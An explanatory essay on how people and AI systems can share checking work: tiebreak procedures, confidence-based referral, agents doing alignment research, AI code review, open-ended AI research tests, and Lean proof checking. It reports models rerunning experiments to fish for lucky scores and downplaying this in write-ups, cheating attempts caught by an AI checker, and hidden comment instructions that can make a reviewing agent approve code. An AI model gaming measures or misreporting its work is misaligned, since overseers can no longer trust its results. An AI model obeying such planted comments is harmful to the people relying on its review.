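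MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, used a simple, fixed division of work in which software decided how many radiologists read each mammogram. Xu and colleagues tried a more ambitious division, in which GPT-5 mini split each question into parts, answered them and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. In small samples, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve on detecting deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so the participants had no chance to judge the point that mattered.

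### Combining independent judgements

People can also judge a case without seeing the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues studied a procedure in which one person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

The review condition shows why this can work. Let *h* be each person's accuracy on yes-or-no cases, and suppose that everyone's errors are independent. The procedure corrects an AI error only if both people are right, so *c* = *h*². It overturns a right answer only if both are wrong, so *w* = (1 − *h*)². It therefore beats the AI alone if

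$$a < \frac{h^2}{h^2 + (1-h)^2}$$

If people are 80% accurate, *c* is 64% and *w* is 4%, so the procedure improves on any AI that is less than about 94% accurate. One person who judged each case independently and always made the final decision would improve only on an AI that is less than 80% accurate.

Errors are not independent, because the same cases are often hard for both people and AI systems. In the datasets, the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of disputes where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of disputes where it was wrong. In all 10 datasets, the procedure still did better than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, though it did not always beat the AI alone. It gained most from the AI's right answers, which were much more common than its errors.

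A second person had to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases, which adds to the cost. A hospital could reserve its senior doctors for those cases, where a more accurate person has the greatest effect. The results come from recombining judgements that people had already made, so nobody has yet seen how tiebreakers behave when they know that every case is disputed. The procedure also depends on people being reasonably good at the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, it did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations.

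### Referring selected cases

Review is most useful where the AI is least accurate, so an organisation can send only those cases to a person. For example, an AI might be right about 891 of the 900 cases it is confident about and 59 of the 100 it is unsure about, or 950 of 1,000 overall. The reviewer corrects half the errors but makes 5% of the right answers wrong.

| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
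|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| All 1,000 | 25 | 47.5 | 92.8% |
| The 100 unsure ones | 20.5 | 3 | 96.8% |

When the same reviewer checks a tenth of the cases instead of all of them, review produces a gain rather than a loss. Moehring recommends a version of this, in which decisions are automated when the AI's confidence is high and people concentrate on the harder ones.

The arrangement works only if the AI is wrong more often when it is unsure. If the 100 referred cases were no harder than the rest, the reviewer would correct 2.5 errors and change almost 5 right answers to wrong ones. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. The researchers suggest looking for better signals, such as internal activity that indicates when the model is confidently wrong. An organisation can check its own system by comparing the AI's accuracy on confident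 and unsure cases before it stops reviewing either group. It should then keep checking a small random sample of the confident cases, because a new kind of error could otherwise appear there unnoticed.

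## Whether AI systems can question objectives and check results themselves

A receptionist who reviews the clinic's call list can correct individual forecasts, but nothing on the list shows that absence was the wrong thing to predict. Someone also has to judge the design, and whether that must be a person may depend on which of three jobs is involved. The first is to say what is wanted, such as finding patients who are too ill to travel. The second is to check that the measure, here recorded absences, captures that aim. The third is to check the results, as the receptionist did when they noticed that the Monday forecasts made no sense. An AI system could be good at one of these jobs and poor at the others.

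### Agents that beat researchers' ideas

The strongest evidence for automation comes from research on alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves against people's intentions, such as deceiving them or agreeing with their false beliefs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten such failures in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours and could build on the other agents' results.

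For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the model's score before the new training. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root. A method that closes the whole gap on one benchmark and none on another has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of √(1 × 0) = 0, so an agent could not succeed by fixing only the easiest benchmark. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

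For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

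The contest was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and on three of the seven failures no human idea scored above zero once it had to pass the check for damage. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. But in practice people would use such agents to run many cheap experiments, and an agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

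AI also did much of the checking. A second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before training and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. A later search of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, none of which became a reported result. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on a combined measure of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training.

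People still chose which failures to target, and chose and validated the benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks mattered because when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Some failures have no benchmark, perhaps because they are new in the most advanced models, so agents have nothing to optimise. As future research, Chen and colleagues suggest building a program that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test.

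### Replacing human code review

In most software companies, a programmer reads a colleague's code change before it goes into the product. Martin Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can now take over this check for routine changes. Review takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, yet one study at Microsoft concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", at least not deep logic errors. Monperrus expects human review to work even worse on code written by agents, because there is too much of it to read and a tired reviewer will approve anything that looks plausible and passes the tests.

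Chen and Stratton found that review became the bottleneck when firms adopted coding agents, which fits Monperrus's argument about volume. But weak human review does not show that agents review better. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on agents' success on SWE-bench, whose grader has passed many wrong patches.

Agents may also miss the same bugs. Suppose each agent misses 10% of serious bugs. If three agents' mistakes were independent, all three would miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if half of the bugs that one agent misses are bugs that none of the agents can detect, the three together will still miss about 5%, 50 times as many. Monperrus recommends using different models for this reason, though they may have learned from much of the same code. Someone can also hide an instruction in a code comment telling a reviewing agent to approve the change, and *The End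 of Code Review* acknowledges that no complete defence exists.

Even under this proposal, people would still handle high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable. Developers would also spend more of their time stating requirements precisely, because an agent can check code only against requirements that someone has given it.

### Research that needs a new idea

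AI systems have done much worse when they had to produce original research and report it honestly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared their work with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper by human researchers. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 GPU-hours.

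On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and when Epoch AI compared the two methods after similar training times, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which raises the best score by luck alone, and their transcripts show that both recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

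Both models recognised a flaw in the measure, which was that a higher score would not mean a better method, but they exploited it and did not clearly report it. Chen and colleagues found the same behaviour on a smaller scale. Of the 39 cheating attempts, 26 were reruns of an unchanged method, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Someone who relies on an AI system to check a measure therefore needs to know both that it can find flaws and that it will report them.

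Two newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Neither fully matched the original, so lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. Owen and Bye compared the models against only one technique, and another might have been easier to match. In a separate test by Prime Intellect, an AI company, the agents never produced a fundamentally new method, though some models chose and interpreted experiments much better than others.

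Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks that had no score to optimise. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus computing for experiments. Each agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6 and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1.

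The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, but their research decisions were poor. One settled on an approach after five of its planned 42 hours of exploration. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were bad, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

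AI reviewers had found many of the faults. In one paper, the agent looked for a way to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had objected that six failed attempts did not establish the conclusion. The agent usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of running the better experiments it needed. The reviews also listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight.

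The AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, and the experts agreed. But a program that always answered "reject" would have had the same record, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer would recognise good research. The test covered only two papers, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the submissions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

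Later models do better at research work, but not reliably. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on the grading criteria for tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Researchers' ideas did not help the agents in Chen and colleagues' study, possibly because an agent that can test 150 ideas in two days hardly needs to choose well among them at the start. When one project takes months, a bad choice wastes far more time.

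*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make such choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, and a model had to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

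The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs. Other researchers would have chosen it in an estimated 77%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 10 percentage points either way, so it was probably worse than the researchers but may have been little better than chance. It chose the favourite in 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

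Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The test is too small to rank the models reliably.

The researchers are also much less consistent on ordinary pairs than the human figure suggests, because the benchmark contains only clear cases. Their estimated agreement before discussion and filtering was only 53%. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and could not search the web. No one carried out the proposals to see which research succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

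### What a proof checker settles

The three jobs are easiest to tell apart in mathematics, because a program can do one part of the checking almost perfectly. People or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, whose checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Until recently, translating a research paper into Lean took experts a lot of work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do it for their own results.

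In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, about 45% of which included some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean's checker catches that kind of mistake, but it doesn't check whether the theorem is the one its author meant to state.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version leaves out "positive", and Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, though it would reject any proof of it.

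A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous because someone can then prove the wrong statement. If someone had accidentally required *a* and *b* to be equal, the statement would be true and a student could prove it. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" might think it was a proof of Fermat's theorem.

An expert can easily compare two lines of code with a sentence, but some statements are far longer. The company Axiom used AI to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. The post's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of the most intricate definitions. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a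 wrong one would probably have made the theorem false.

Sometimes the code and the paper openly differ. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They claim that a space can have the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space would disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that, according to a separate build report, Lean accepted the proof of one such counterexample, while the papers also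 claim there are infinitely many.

AI could do more of this comparison, which doesn't logically require a person. A system could try simple values such as *a* = *b* = *c* = 0, or translate the theorem a second time without seeing the first translation and look for differences. But a translation succeeds only if the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, so when two translations differ, someone has to find out which one matches.

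A proof cannot establish whether a theorem was worth proving. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that knowledge is worth having only once it contributes to understanding. If nobody seriously doubted a theorem, a checked proof of it is valuable only for what mathematicians can do with it, such as generalising it or connecting it to other branches of mathematics.

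Avigad and colleagues describe cases in which a correct proof did little for understanding. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time. The Lean proof left little doubt about the result, but the version in ordinary language is mostly incomprehensible. The announcement angered mathematicians, partly because they worried that focusing only on correctness would discourage the exploration and understanding that the problem's prize was meant to encourage. Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a theorem about packing spheres in higher dimensions before the team already working on it had finished. The team tried to clean up the AI's code but found it easier to start again, still with help from AI.

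AI proofs can still help people understand mathematics. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, because other mathematicians learned from it and built on it. People can also reasonably want different things from a theorem. An engineer who needs to know whether a formula always holds may be satisfied with a checked proof that nobody understands.

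### Who may set a goal and who can spot a bad one

Even if purposes must come from people, as is often argued from cases like this, it doesn't follow that people are best at noticing when a goal is badly stated. The argument, which may hold for today's systems, is that a program supplying another program's criterion needs a criterion of its own, so the chain has to end with someone who wanted something.

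Companies already leave many decisions to AI. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, and that Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its research. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Both accounts could be right, because the percentage of decisions people make doesn't show who is in control. People might make only five decisions in every hundred, but one of those five could be which system to build.

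At the clinic, too, the authority to set an objective is separate from the ability to see its flaws. The director has the authority to decide what the clinic is for because the director answers to the patients and to whoever pays. The receptionist lacks that authority but may be the first to notice that "missed" includes people who phoned to cancel. An AI system could likewise find every flaw in the clinic's objective and still have no right to choose a different one, just as an accountant who understands a client's finances better than the client does can't decide how the client spends the money.

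Whether AI can spot a badly stated goal is an empirical question. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before making consequential decisions. That is the relevant ability, but a company's description of its own product is weak evidence that the product has it.

A proper test would give a system descriptions of projects, some with a target that doesn't fit the stated aim, and count how many bad targets and how many good ones it flags. Suppose it flags 80% of bad targets and 30% of good ones, and 20 of a company's 100 projects have a bad target. It would flag 40 projects, 16 of them correctly. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the company would find 16 bad targets in less than seven hours, before it builds anything. The test would need new examples, because a model may repeat from its training data that cost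 was a bad proxy for patients' needs without being able to find the next such mistake.

Authority is of little use to someone who can't understand what they are approving. A director who approves an AI-written objective without knowing what it leaves out is in no better position than a reviewer with 200 cases a day. The director could use a second system to explain the objective and look for gaps, or delegate the choice within limits and keep the power to take it back.

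Making AI systems more capable does not remove the need to ask people what they want. In the earlier example, someone had to decide that missing an illness was 19 times as bad as a false alarm. An AI system might predict the figure that patients would choose after careful thought, perhaps more accurately than their doctor could. But if the patients, once they understand the consequences, say that 5 is closer to what they want than the system's figure, the prediction was wrong.
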